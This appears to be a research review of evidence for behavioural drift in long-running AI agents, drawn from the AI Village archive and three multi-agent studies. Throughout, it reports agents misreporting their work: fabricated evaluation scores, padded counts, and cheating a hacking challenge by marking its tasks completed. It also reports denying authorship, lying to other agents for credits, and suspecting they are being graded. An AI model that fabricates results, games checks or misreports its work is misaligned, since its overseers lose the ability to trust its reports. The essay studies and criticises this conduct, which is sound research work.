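Tekofsky thinks the newer models of late 2025 tend to be more truthful, among other improvements. She may be right, but she gives no rates, and her November study suggests otherwise. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 had joined only weeks before the emails, and their claims were as wild as the other agents'. In one of its first emails about the game, Sonnet 4.5 told a video maker that it had followed his channel "for years".

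3.7 Sonnet, the oldest of the four, seemed the most truthful agent in the village until staff read its emails, so an agent's reputation for honesty evidently depends on which of its outputs someone has checked.

In June 2026 staff again set a goal of beating games, and AI Digest's *Beat the hardest game you can!* (2026) credits Claude Opus 4.6 with twelve wins. That is probably real progress since the previous August, when no agent won a game. But the same kind of summary wrongly credited Opus 4.1 with winning Mahjong, so the twelve wins need checking against what appeared on screen.

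Some of the newer agents' misleading reports contain numbers that may well be correct but are weak evidence of whether the agent did its job. Claude Opus 4.5 was supposed to gain subscribers but kept reporting views. It acknowledged this on 9 November, a day staff had set aside for reflection, according to AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.5*. Claude Opus 4.6 logged 28,200 sudoku "completions" in one day, and Binksmith eventually told it to stop padding. AI Digest's *Claude Sonnet 4.6* concludes that this agent follows "whatever is countable" and seldom asks whether the count measures anything real.

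Results recorded outside an agent's own account can also mislead. In the 2025 chess tournament, the only checkmates came from agents that used Stockfish, a chess program, instead of choosing their own moves. A reader's comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, describes village agents that cheated at a hacking challenge by setting its tasks to completed. A researcher who relied on that scoreboard would have been relying on the agents' own claims.

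False claims in agents' reports could become harder to catch as the agents write better. The clearest sign is that Sonnet 4.5, when summarizing the games week, accepted a crude claim that one look at the board would have refuted. A more capable agent would probably give a more coherent account, with fewer of the contradictions that make readers suspicious. If staff then found fewer false claims, the agents might be more honest, or their remaining errors might be harder to see. Finding out which would require checking random samples of claims from older and newer agents equally thoroughly.

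Newer agents sometimes correct themselves. Opus 4.6 withdrew a premature claim that "28/28" items met a standard, and Opus 4.5 admitted that timestamps it had submitted for the agent census were "rounded/manual". But such corrections are also self-reports, and they can be false. Opus 4.5 publicly denied writing a blog reply that it had written.

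## What the published archive records and what it omits

Since June 2026, outside researchers have been able to check the agents' reports. That month, Binksmith announced that the village's data was available on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, because the staff could study only a fraction of it. AI Digest calls the release a nearly complete export of its database and refreshes it about once a week. Applicants explain why they want the data, and staff review each request by hand. Researchers must cite AI Digest, tell it about anything they publish, and agree not to identify individuals or train AI systems on the data without written permission.

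These terms are reasonable, but they hinder two useful checks. Anyone who wants to fine-tune a model to spot false claims needs permission, and asking a stranger whether an agent's email arrived could mean identifying that person.

### What each table can establish

The sizes below come from a July 2026 copy of the dataset's description.

| Table | Rows | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Events | about 233,000 | The order in which agents talked, waited, paused, used their computers and searched their history |
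| Chat messages | about 123,000 | Who said what, in which room and when |
| Computer sessions | about 37,000 | Which agent was working, and on what stated aim |
| Computer-use turns | about 1.14 million | Each action, the model's own messages and what the tool returned |
| Screenshots | stored as separate files | What the screen showed at each turn |
| Memory entries | about 165,000 | What an agent wrote down for its later sessions |
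| Claude Code messages | about 245,000 | The full message stream of the few agents that ran in Claude Code |
| Village goals | about 45 | What the group was supposed to be doing, with start and end times |
| Agents | 31 | Model name, goal and amount of text processed |
| Summaries | about 800 | Where to start looking |

By late November, AI Digest listed about 60 past and present agents on its site, so a study should give the date of the copy it used. It should also use timestamps instead of the village's day numbers, which include idle weekends.

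The row counts can mislead too. If agents wrote one memory note per 40 actions, as the scaffold suggests, 1.14 million turns would produce about 28,500 notes, far fewer than the 165,000 rows. Agents may consolidate much more often than that, or one note may take up several rows. Anyone counting consolidations has to work this out first from the column reference that comes with the data.

The archive is most useful for research on drift because it has both an agent's notes and the events behind them. A researcher can find the first memory entry that contains a belief, then read the turns just before it to see where the belief came from. AI Digest's profile of Gemini 3.1 Pro gives an example of what a researcher might find. On 3 November 2026, Tekofsky asked the agent not to post on Twitter "during this time". Two days later, its memory still quoted her request, but the status line underneath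 described its posting methods as "permanently suspended". Someone who read only the status line would think that staff had imposed a permanent ban.

### What is missing

AI Digest withholds the logs of raw model calls, which contain the exact prompts, though it may release them to vetted researchers. It hasn't published the scaffold's code either. A researcher can reconstruct much of a prompt from the agent's memory, the recent chat and its latest actions, but not the instructions that staff wrote.

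Researchers sometimes need those instructions to interpret an agent's behavior. When GPT-5.1 corrected Gemini 3.1 Pro about replying to people, Gemini insisted that its own prompt allowed it. Nobody can tell who was right without seeing both prompts. Researchers could also misread the behavior of Gemini models if they didn't know about the extra reminders those models receive. Binksmith quotes one reminder to look up an element's coordinates before every click, a habit that researchers might otherwise mistake for caution.

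The redactions probably matter less. AI Digest replaced a small number of screenshots that contained personal information, many of them by mistake, and marked each one so researchers can count them. It also removed passwords, server addresses and images embedded in messages.

A bigger gap is that the July copy covers only one village. Staff also run side villages, and in August 2026 one had 11 agents and was open to humans, according to *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident*. Agents in the two villages could influence each other. DeepSeek-V3.2's list of projects includes a space for coordination between them. Unless later copies include the side village, a belief could enter the main chat from a conversation that isn't in the archive.

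The summaries are the weakest part of the archive. A model wrote them without seeing inside the computer sessions, so it had to rely on what agents said in the chat. According to the summary of the 2025 merchandise contest in AI Digest's timeline, Gemini 2.5 Pro never managed to list a single product. It had listed its T-shirt, but it had complained so much about its computer that the summarizer presumably accepted its account.

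### What the changelog can and can't explain

Because the code is closed, AI Digest publishes a dated changelog covering prompts, tools, memory, models and the roster, to help researchers separate changes in the agents from changes in the scaffold. If every agent starts writing shorter messages on the day staff edit the prompt, the edit is the likely cause.

A change in behavior on a day without a changelog entry may still have an outside cause. Gemini 3.1 Pro's search for followers in autumn 2026 was interrupted three times. Twitter suspended its account after it reached about 145 followers. On 12 October it got a new goal, to gain followers on a site called delve.town. In November, Tekofsky told it to stop posting on Twitter. The new goal belongs in the table of individual goals and her message in the chat table, while the suspension might appear only in a screenshot or in the agent's complaints.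 A researcher who plotted its posts against the changelog alone could easily mistake the effects of all three for drift. An unannounced update by the model's provider wouldn't appear in any of these records.

When several changes happen together, their effects are hard to separate, even if the changelog lists every change. On 6 July 2026, for example, the agents got longer days, a single chat room and separate goals. A change that affects only some agents is more informative, because the others can serve as a comparison. Subtracting the shift in the unaffected agents' behavior from the shift in the affected agents' behavior removes the effect of whatever happened to everyone. This works less well if the two groups talk to each other, since the unaffected agents may copy the new behavior.

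An instruction can also affect an agent after the changelog stops listing it. If the agent copies a rule from its prompt into memory, it may keep following the rule after staff delete the original. The behavior then depends on the agent's memory, although it came from the scaffold.

### Checking one claim

During a research goal in 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro presented an evaluation of 160 items. GPT-5.5 challenged it, and Gemini admitted that it had no way to call a language model there and had written a script that produced scores from its own "known priors". Someone working from the archive could check the same claim in five steps:

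1. Find the chat message and split it into parts that can be true or false. Here, one part is that 160 scores exist, and another is that a model produced them by judging the items.
2. Find the agent's computer sessions before the message and read their stated aims. If no session has anything to do with the evaluation, that is already a warning.
3. Read the turns in those sessions. The text of the script would show whether it ever sent an item to a model.
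4. Look at the screenshots, to see whether the script ran and what it displayed.
5. Look for a trace outside the village's own logs, such as a repository, a web page or a reply from a stranger.

For most claims about what an agent did in the world, later steps are more reliable than earlier ones. The table starts with the most reliable.

| Evidence | Good for | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Outside trace | Whether the result exists where other people can see it | Pages change or disappear, and rarely show who did the work or how |
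| Screenshot | What the computer displayed | Staff may have redacted it, and a page can look finished before anything is saved |
| Turn | What the agent clicked or ran, and what came back | A click can miss, and a script can print anything |
| Session | Who was working, when and on what | It gives the aim and not the outcome |
| Chat message | What the agent claimed, and when | The claim may be false |

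The order changes when the question is how an agent got its result. A repository with Gemini's 160 scores would look the same whether a model had judged the items or a script had generated made-up numbers, so the turn containing the script is much better evidence.

DeepSeek-V3.2 works without images, so readers have to use the text each command returned in place of screenshots. That text would have been enough to raise doubts about the seven GitHub comments it claimed to have posted, but checking GitHub, as Claude Opus 4.8 did, is quicker and more certain.

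Outside traces have problems too. An account's name doesn't always identify the agent behind a post. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro often posted on GitHub for other agents until staff told it to stop. Traces can also move. The agents stored their projects on GitHub in June 2026, but by November the village's project list pointed to GitLab. Agents can also misread real traces. DeepSeek saw timestamps updating on Moltbook, a site for AI agents, and took this as proof that administrators were reviewing it. It later admitted that the updates were automatic.

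Some claims can be tested better by redoing the work. DeepSeek once reported a streak of successful checks on a mathematical problem and a time of 43 seconds, but it had used the wrong script, and a rerun took 563.9 seconds.

### From one claim to a rate

Nobody can go through these steps for 123,000 chat messages, so a study of the whole archive will probably have a model grade them. If the model makes mistakes, the rate it finds is

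observed rate = true rate × share of false claims caught + (1 − true rate) × share of honest claims wrongly flagged

Suppose, in an invented example, that 2% of an agent's claims are false, and that a grader catches 80% of the false claims but also flags 3% of the honest ones. The grader will report that 4.5% of claims are false, and nearly two thirds of its flags will be wrong. Now suppose the agent's style becomes more grandiose over the year and the grader starts flagging 5% of its honest claims. The reported rate rises to 6.5% without any change in the agent's honesty.

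Researchers can correct for this by checking a random sample by hand. The sample has to include claims the grader passed as well as those it flagged, to show how many it missed. It also has to cover each agent and period separately, because one overall error rate would hide the problem in the example. Researchers should also give the grader the turns and screenshots, because a grader with only the chat will repeat the mistake in the merchandise summary.

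AI Digest's own figures need similar care. Its profiles give the share of requests that agents "followed through" on, but don't define the phrase. If a model judged this from chat alone, the figure could partly measure how often agents said they had finished. The staff also claim that DeepSeek dupes other agents at the highest rate they have detected, but they don't explain how they measured this. DeepSeek writes far more messages than most agents, which gives staff more chances to catch it.

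Even simple message rates depend on which hours are counted. Gemini 3.1 Pro's profile lists its rate as about 3 chat messages an hour in one place and 5.4 in another. The higher number comes from a chart of twelve agents that seem to have shared the #best room, so it may cover only that period. Claude Opus 4.6's rate is 4.3 messages an hour in the same chart but 0.2 in GPT-5.6 Luna's profile. Both could be right for different months, but a researcher who compared the two profiles could find a large change where there was none.

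The timeline also uses "agent hours" in a way that is easy to misread. It lists 15 for the first week of September 2025, when seven agents each worked three hours a day for five days. The figure evidently counts the hours the village was running, so dividing it by seven to get hours per agent would inflate each agent's hourly output sevenfold.

Agents also use their hours differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro once miscalculated a pause and stayed paused for a whole day. At other times it ran scripts that produced thousands of supposed game completions, so a count of completions would mostly measure the scripts' output. Researchers can at least use the events table to separate waiting and pausing from work.

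A larger sample of messages can't make up for there being only one main village. Its agents read the same chat and often share a goal, so they aren't independent observations. A standard formula for the effective number of observations in a group of n is

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

With an assumed correlation of 0.3, the 31 agents count as about three independent ones. For a question about the village as a whole, such as whether its culture becomes more cautious with age, there is only one case. Side villages could add cases if staff kept them separate. *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests* describes starting one with agents that had empty memories. The village cost on the order of $10,000 a month in June 2026, when it ran half as many hours as it does now, so a full second copy would be expensive for a small nonprofit but not for an AI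 company.

### Which episodes get written up

Most of what the public knows about the village comes from people who picked out something interesting. Kozobarich and Horwitz say they watch the agents sometimes for research and sometimes just for fun. Binksmith says staff miss a great deal.

Published posts cover the agents unevenly. In November 2026, AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers* listed 23 posts, nearly all about the village. Five have Gemini 2.5 Pro in their titles, alone or with another agent, and none names a GPT model. Gemini's history deserves attention, but the number of posts about it isn't evidence of how common such histories are. Nobody is likely to write about an agent that quietly did its work for a year, though its record would be just as informative about drift.

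The staff's comparison of the village with the Hugging Face attack is also shaped by hindsight, because they went through OpenAI's findings and looked for village episodes that matched. They acknowledge this, and also that their data might contain a pattern they haven't seen, in which agents leave their assigned goals to gain something for the group. The archive may contain evidence of behavior that staff haven't noticed, since they found the 64 stated plans to fabricate something only by searching reasoning summaries.

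### Outside work on the data

So far, outside research on the village consists mainly of case studies, such as the guest post on Gemini's "compounding misalignment" and floomf2653's reconstruction of the unpaid loan. These can establish what happened in one episode, often better than the summaries do, but not how common such episodes are.

Larger projects are only beginning. AI Digest has announced grants of $1,000 to $6,000 for people to explore the data and write up their findings. It has also published the winners of the Swarmchasing Hackathon, under the subtitle "The first known Chinese fleet of agents", which suggests that at least one winner looked for agents outside the village. A post on persuasion covers DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two agents that staff had already singled out for goal drift. MATS offers its fellows projects such as searching the logs for deception or for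 messages hidden in ordinary text, and designing better ways to monitor agents. This work should produce better evidence, but it does not yet show whether drift is common or rare.

None of the titles on AI Digest's list mentions a null result. Sage has asked researchers to report uninteresting findings by private message so that it can steer others away from dead ends. That will save researchers time, but if ten of them look for drift and one finds it, readers may see only the positive result. Publishing a list of the questions researchers have investigated would be an easy remedy.

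The dataset comes with one small example analysis, which finds that Claude agents have said "genuinely" 2.3 times as much as all the other agents combined. The description doesn't mention any correction for how much each group writes, and the comparison has no dates, so it can't show whether any agent picked up the word in the village.

Binksmith suggests studying how the agents' cooperativeness varies over time, which is closer to drift. AI Digest's counts for a single agent may be too small for this. Gemini 3.1 Pro made 119 requests of other agents, and they agreed to 96% of them. If these requests were split into an earlier and a later half, the agreement rate would have to differ by about seven percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Pooling all the agents would give larger numbers, but new agents could then change the average.

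## Controlled multi-agent runs lasting hours to weeks

Researchers can keep new agents from distorting the average by running their own controlled experiment. They start several groups of agents with empty memories and the same prompts and tools, and change one thing between the groups. If the groups behave differently, that change is the likely cause.

Researchers also have to repeat each version of an experiment, because a language model's choices are partly random and one agent's odd choice can change what the whole group does. Suppose they run two versions three times each, and agents lie more in every run of the first version than in any run of the second. There are 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three, so chance alone would produce this result one time in 20. With only one run of each version, agents will nearly always lie more in one than in the other, and researchers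 can't tell whether the difference is due to chance.

To show drift, a study has to find a change over time within a group, and preferably show that the change depends on the agents' memories. A difference between groups isn't enough, because it may have been there from the start.

Three studies use this kind of design with groups of agents. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran the same simulated town on different models. *MICROVERSE* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) let agents rewrite descriptions of their own character while competing for water. *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026) made coding agents bargain over a shared computer.

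| Study | Agents | What varied | Runs | Length | Measure of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akkil and colleagues | Five towns of 10 | Model | "Several" per town, one reported | 15 days | Crimes, lies, votes and other counts |
| Ng and colleagues | 25 | Cost of water; how easily agents reflect | 9 and 3 | Up to 300 steps and 40 steps | Edits to an agent's stated moral boundaries |
| Kumar and colleagues | 5 | Model, memory, budget, deadline, bidding rule | More than 1,500 trajectories in all | Up to four tasks, usually 25 minutes each | Share of bargaining rounds that show each of 21 strategies |

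None of these studies ran an agent alone, so the single-agent baseline has to come from the stock-market experiments by Arike and colleagues and the 2026 tests of coding agents. In both, agents drifted from their instructions with no other agents to imitate or argue with, so researchers can't attribute all the drift in a group study to the group.

### Emergence World

Each of the five towns has more than 40 locations and ten agents with set roles, such as scientist or conflict mediator. Each agent has a searchable record of events, a diary and a list of its relationships that last for the whole run. It loses energy constantly and dies if it runs out. Recharging costs credits, which agents earn by presenting their achievements to each other and voting on who deserves a grant. They can also pass laws if 70% of them agree. Four towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth mixed all four.

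The crime totals below come from *Emergence World*, a blog post by the developer, Emergence AI, because the paper shows them only as curves, except for the mixed town. The paper's total for that town is much lower than the post's.

| Town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end | Verified deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 18, plus 11 in declared experiments |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 5 |
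| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0, after about four days | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0, within seven days | 0 |
| Mixed | 352 (post) or 237 (paper) | 3 | 12 |

A crime here means a completed punch, theft or arson. Failed attempts, threats and lies don't count. Verdict reports 111 arsons and 507 physical conflicts in the Gemini town. The remaining 65 crimes were presumably thefts.

Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times but don't say how many, and they report one run they consider representative. They write that the kind of outcome was the same each time but the numbers varied. If so, luck is unlikely to explain the gap between no crimes and hundreds. But without the other runs, nobody can judge the smaller differences, including most of those in the mixed town.

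The paper describes the 15 days as "real-time" in one place and as simulated time in another. They were probably real days, since the town's clock and weather follow New York's and the logs cover the dates from 29 March to 14 April, though that makes 17 dates rather than 15.

Press reports treated the results as a ranking. Angelo (2026) is titled *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*, and Donmez (2026) singles out Claude as the only model that kept all ten agents alive and recorded no crimes. Akkil and colleagues say they are not ranking models, and the crime totals are a poor basis for doing so. The Grok and Gemini towns both had about 46 crimes a day, and Grok's total is lower only because its agents died early. The GPT-5-mini agents hardly did anything, including what they needed to do to survive, so their two crimes are weak evidence of restraint.

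The models weren't equally matched either. The paper describes them as cheaper versions of a similar tier, but Claude Sonnet is Anthropic's middle model, not its smallest, and the Grok version ran without a reasoning step. Some of the gap between companies may therefore be due to model size or to whether the model reasons before acting.

The prompts were also inconsistent about crime. They listed punching among the ways to gain influence, which every agent needed, and then said that violence was criminal. The arson tool's description read "use it only if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". The conflict mediator's role called for physical confrontations. A model that treats this setup as a game will commit more crimes than one that treats the prohibitions as binding, even if both would behave equally well in a real job.

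Emergence AI has a commercial interest in how people read the study. According to Tech Monitor, the company builds autonomous agents and orchestration systems for businesses. Its post ends by arguing that future systems need formally verified safety architectures. This is a reason to check its interpretation carefully, though the company has released the prompts and logs needed to do so.

### Which differences were there from the start

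Most of the gap between the Grok and Claude towns appeared on the first day, so it isn't drift. In the Grok town, one agent punched another within hours, and the victim immediately hit back. By the end of that day, half the agents had committed violations. In the Claude town, agents proposed and passed twelve measures on the first day, including a tax on inaction.

The Claude agents' habit of agreeing with each other also started early. They cast 98% of their votes in favor, which Emergence AI interprets as rubber-stamping. But a proposal passed automatically once six agents besides its author had backed it, and the agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, just under six per proposal. Voting may often have ended before any opponents voted, in which case the 98% would reflect the voting rule as much as the agents' behavior.

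The Gemini town is a better candidate for drift. Akkil and colleagues had another Gemini model read all 70,489 logged actions from the five towns and flag possible violations. In the Gemini town, it flagged about 36 actions a day in the first week and 73 a day in the last. Besides completed crimes, these counts include failed attempts and cases where an agent only wrote about an earlier crime. Agents with longer histories have more crimes to write about, so the real increase may be smaller. Akkil and colleagues describe the town's total of completed crimes as rising almost in a straight line, which would mean the daily rate hardly changed.

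### Late deception in the Claude town

The Claude agents committed no crimes, but their town had more verified deceptions than any other. In the typical case, an agent told several others that it had no credits left and would shut down unless they sent it one, when the town's ledger showed it still had some. The other eleven flagged deceptions came from two experiments in which agents spread false claims to see who would believe them.

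The classifier raised no flags in the first nine days and all 29 from 7 April onward. One lie to five neighbors counts as five flags, so the 29 flags represent only about six episodes. If six episodes were spread at random across the 17 dates, all six would fall in the last eight about 1 time in 90. This calculation assumes the episodes are independent, but they may not be, because one successful plea for credits could inspire the next.

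This is the clearest sign of drift within a town in the study. The model, the prompt's fixed text and the standard tools stayed the same, and lying appeared only after the agents had lived together for more than a week. Their own laws may have contributed, since the paper says articles on falsifiability rewarded the experiments. Credits may also have become scarcer, which would give even an agent with no memory a reason to beg. One could separate these explanations by putting a Claude agent with an empty memory into the town as it stood on 7 April.

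It is unclear whether the lies broke a rule. The paper's description of the setup lists deception among the things agents were told not to do, but the prohibitions reproduced in the appendix cover only violence, theft and arson. The paper also defines these "soft violations" as breaking no explicit rule.

Akkil and colleagues conclude that early monitoring could predict a town's eventual outcome because that outcome is essentially fixed within the first week. This may be true of whether a town collapses, but all the known lies in the Claude town came after the first week, so monitoring only that week would have missed them.

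*Agent Drift* (January 2026) gives a much more exact figure for when drift begins, a median of 73 interactions. That figure is a projection from a simulation framework, and nobody observed it in deployed agents. It depends on assumptions about how agents deteriorate that the projection can't confirm, so it shouldn't serve as a benchmark for agents in the village or in Emergence World.

The deception audit also shows that a model can be a poor grader. A check against the records confirmed only 12 of the model's 28 deception flags in the mixed town. Seven were false alarms, and nine couldn't be verified either way. The model sometimes flagged an agent for truthfully reporting another agent's theft.

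### Claude agents in the mixed town

Emergence AI says that Claude agents, peaceful among themselves, "adopted coercive tactics" in the mixed town, and takes this as evidence that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its neighbors. But the paper's logs show only three violations by the town's two Claude agents. Kade committed all three in one quarrel, and Lovely committed none.

On day 10, Kade threatened a Gemini agent called Flora once and stole credits from it twice, after Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. These were Kade's only violations in 4,122 actions in the mixed town. The threat wasn't a crime under the paper's definition, which excludes threats.

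This looks more like retaliation than a new norm. An agent that had come to accept theft would probably have stolen again, or from someone else. The comparison with the all-Claude town doesn't settle which it was, because nobody there burned down Kade's home. If someone had, Kade might have retaliated on its first day. The platform can stage sudden shocks, so the researchers could test this by setting fire to a Claude agent's home on day 1 in one run and on day 10 in another.

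The two Claude agents also kept some constructive habits during this period. On day 12, Lovely published a statistical analysis that cited four earlier papers from the town, one of them by Kade, and registered predictions to score later. Lovely also built a brick monument to the agents that had died.

Grok's behavior changed more than Claude's. Grok agents committed violations in 4.6% of their actions in their own town, but only 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues suggest that calmer neighbors restrained them. They may be right, but the two rates cover different roles. In the mixed town, Grok played the scientist, the capability architect and the intelligence specialist. In its own town, it also played the conflict mediator and six other roles. Comparing the same three roles in both towns would be fairer, and the published logs should allow it. Grok agents in their own town also had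 neighbors who hit back, so each punch could lead to several more.

Crime in the mixed town rose quickly and then leveled off, which the paper treats as its main evidence that the group changed its members' behavior. The paper suggests that the behavior had run its course or that the agents had developed some restraint. A simpler explanation may be that seven of the ten agents died, which is when the blog post says the curve flattened. The post also describes an agent called Mira that cast the deciding vote for its own removal. Every town had a Mira, but if this was the one in the mixed town, the vote removed the agent responsible for 102 of the 237 violations in the paper.

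These counts need checking too. The paper's table lists 28 arsons for Flora, while an appendix lists 56. The table also includes Kade's threat, though its caption lists only punches, thefts and arson. If it also includes other agents' threats, the number of actual crimes is below 237 and even further from the 352 in the post.

### Agents that edit their own identity

Ng and colleagues studied something closer to value drift, or at least to changes in what agents say about their values. They put 25 agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, on a 50-by-50 grid where an agent dies if it runs out of water. Each agent starts with a profile of its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals. The profiles range from deeply helpful to ruthless. The original profile never changes, but the agent can edit a working copy.

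An agent can edit the copy only when it reflects. It scores each new memory from 1 to 10 for importance, and when the total reaches a threshold, the scaffold shows it both profiles and some important memories and prompts it to say whether it has changed. The simulation also saves every agent's profile at fixed intervals, so the record doesn't depend on agents noticing changes in themselves.

In the first experiment, agents used 1, 2 or 3 units of water per step, with three runs at each level. Across the nine runs, they added 111 moral boundaries to their profiles, and 27 of these were promises not to deceive themselves. One agent wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy."

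Such promises may come from Claude's training as much as from life on the grid. The scaffold prompts an agent to compare its old and new selves, which encourages this kind of confession, and the researchers haven't yet run agents without an assigned character for comparison. They also sorted the additions into themes after seeing them. They acknowledge that the results don't show a lasting change in values or any change in conduct. In the most detailed case, an agent called Hale rewrote its identity five times and eventually described itself as capable of self-deception, but never completed a trade.

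Ng and colleagues expected scarcity to weaken the agents' boundaries. In the runs they report in detail, nine agents changed their boundaries at the lowest water requirement and four at each of the higher ones. This doesn't refute the idea, because nearly all the agents died and could no longer reflect. Even at the lowest requirement, when the grid supplied about 37 units of water per step and the whole group needed 25, only three of the 25 agents survived. A simple program with perfect navigation lasted all 300 steps, so the agents' main problem was apparently reaching the water, and the experiment provides little evidence about how scarcity affects values.

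The second experiment is smaller but more useful for research on drift. It varied only the reflection threshold, with one run of 40 steps at each setting.

| Threshold | Agents that changed their identity | Average step of first change |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 of 25 | 18.6 |
| 80 | 2 of 25 | 27.0 |
| 150 | 1 of 25 | 35.0 |

Agents with a lower reflection threshold changed their profiles sooner and more often. With one run per setting, the exact numbers mean little, but the direction is expected because a lower threshold gives an agent more chances to edit its profile. A scaffold can therefore affect how fast an agent's stated identity changes just by prompting the agent to reflect more often. Two agents with the same model and similar experiences could end up with different profiles because their scaffolds set different thresholds.

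### Bargaining for computer time

Of the three studies, SCARCE has the best evidence that memory changes how agents behave. Kumar and colleagues gave five agents separate programming tasks and one shared computer. Each agent had to rebuild a program from its documentation and a compiled copy that it was allowed to run but not take apart, so it needed time on the computer to learn how the program worked.

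The agents bargained for that time in rounds. Each one stated how long it needed, which place in the queue it wanted and how many credits it would pay. Agents could then send each other private messages before voting on the order. In the standard version, each agent had 1,000 credits and 25 minutes per task, including time spent waiting in the queue. After each task, the agent wrote a report on what had gone wrong and carried its memory into the next task.

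The researchers told the agents to decide mainly by price, but the newer frontier models developed their own rules, such as taking turns, repaying favors and breaking ties by task number. In one round, a GLM-5.3 agent tied with a rival and lobbied to go first, but in its private reasoning it honored an earlier promise and put the rival ahead. One agent wrote that a commitment has to hold even when keeping it means giving something up.

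The researchers then removed the memory that lets agents build on earlier rounds. The numbers below are the shares of GLM-5.3's bargaining rounds that showed each behavior.

| Behavior | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|
| Returning or promising favors | 18% | 0% |
| Forming a coalition | 27% | 0% |
| Staying loyal to a coalition | 6% | 0% |
| Protecting a reputation | 6% | 0% |

Only the memory differed between the two columns, so this comparison comes close to the basic test for drift. But it covers only one model, and memory alone isn't enough to produce these behaviors. GPT-5.6 Luna showed none of them, even when the researchers let it reason longer. Kimi K2.6 also showed none, but its successor, Kimi K3, often showed them. Replacing Kimi K2.6 with Kimi K3 could therefore make a group look as if it had learned to cooperate.

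The alliances often broke down as a run went on, and agents tended to bid against each other instead of trading favors. In runs with unequal deadlines, GLM-5.3 agents with plenty of time bid an average of 46 credits during the first task and 236 during the fourth. They also asked for more time per request, 125 seconds instead of 70. Agents close to their deadline outbid the others at first, but by the third task they were bidding less, apparently because they had concluded they couldn't finish.

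A small change in the negotiation format could reverse the direction of drift. When agents couldn't change their bids during a negotiation, the share of records in which they made or cited a rule fell from 48% in the first task to 37% in the third. When they could change their bids, it rose from 33% to 73%. Kumar and colleagues think agents turned to rules because constant rebidding became burdensome. If they had tested only one version, they might have concluded that agents naturally use rules more over time, or that they use them less.

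The reports between tasks probably caused some of the drift as well. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that these reports encouraged agents to drop any strategy that hadn't led to a finished program. The tasks were so hard that no agent of any model finished one in the first round. An agent could have cooperated well and still read in its report that its approach had failed. Scoring partial progress, or giving some agents tasks they can finish, would show whether cooperation lasts longer when it isn't associated with failure.

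The agents' wording stayed much the same while their strategies changed. The researchers compared the words and three-word sequences in the agents' private reasoning across tasks, and the similarity remained high. The share of new words fell from about 50% to 12%, but that could simply mean that the agents were reusing words. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 did begin to use more of the language of rules and agreements. Apart from that shift, a monitor that looked for changes in an agent's style would have missed the change in its bargaining.

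The agents' bids and time requests are firmer evidence of changing strategies than their messages, because they are actions with consequences. Three language models sorted the messages into the 21 categories and could have misread some of them. The patterns also differed between models, and SCARCE found no statistically significant pattern across the different budgets, deadlines and bidding rules. It shows that agents' strategies can change within a few hours, but it doesn't support a general rule about which way they will change.

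Some GLM-5.3 agents also suspected they were being tested. In the published examples, this happened when an agent had exactly zero seconds left and still had to submit a bid. One reasoned that "the graders likely check" whether it would ask for time it didn't have. Such an agent may be bargaining to impress a grader rather than to get computer time, which could look like a change in strategy. The researchers could remove this trigger by letting agents leave the negotiation when their time runs out.

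## Do short runs reproduce what the long runs show?

Short controlled studies are easier to interpret than the village, but they help explain it only if the same thing happens in both. Reproduction has three grades. A behavior match means the same kind of change appears in the short study. A mechanism match means the change also has the same cause, which researchers can test by removing the suspected cause and seeing whether the change disappears. An experience match means the change appears after a comparable amount of experience.

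With only a behavior match, a fix that works in the laboratory may do nothing in a long deployment, because the agents there may be changing for a different reason. Without an experience match, nobody knows how long a company would have to test an agent to predict its behavior after a year.

In the table below, "reproduced" means a short run reaches all three grades, "partly reproduced" means it reaches one or two, and "untested" means no one has properly checked.

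### Five changes compared

No published study seems to have tried to recreate an episode from the village, so the comparison has to rely on studies that looked for similar changes for other reasons, including two papers on agent memory. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) followed stored notes through repeated rewriting. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) counted how many of a project's requirements survived when a model summarized a long conversation.

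| Change | In the village | In short runs | What is missing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs kept in memory | Gemini 2.5 Pro believes in an adversary for weeks | Notes get less accurate as a model rewrites them (*Memory Is a Derivation*) | A belief that grows because the agent acts on it | Partly reproduced |
| Abandoned goals | Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 pursue their own projects | Summaries drop over half of the requirements (*Facts as First Class Objects*); agents under pressure break visible instructions | Agents that leave a visible goal without outside pressure | Partly reproduced |
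| Spread between agents | Four agents search for a mailing list that never existed | Some models behave differently in mixed company (Akkil and colleagues) | One belief traced from agent to agent, with unexposed agents for comparison | Untested |
| Self-made rules | GPT-5.6 Luna fills its memory with rules against contacting anyone | Agents add moral boundaries (Ng and colleagues) or bargaining rules (Kumar and colleagues) | Rules that build up until the agent stops working | Partly reproduced |
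| Changed cooperation | Agents help each other less automatically in 2026 than in 2025 | Alliances break down within four tasks (Kumar and colleagues) | Evidence that memory caused the village's change | Partly reproduced |

False beliefs have the most laboratory evidence. *Memory Is a Derivation* tracked errors about when an event happened and about whether it was planned, uncertain or done. Both kinds became much more common over successive rounds of rewriting the notes. Notes that turn a plan into a completed action are a plausible source of false reports in the village. An agent that notes a plan to email a charity, and later reads that it emailed the charity, will repeat a false claim without intending to deceive anyone. The paper presents these trends as descriptive because the rounds also differed in other ways, such as the settings of the model that wrote the notes.

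The paper has firmer evidence on the effect of a wrong note. When the researchers changed only the note, models with a distorted note failed 84 to 93 percentage points more often than models with a correct one. A village agent is in a better position because it can often check a note against its screen, though Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to blame the tool first.

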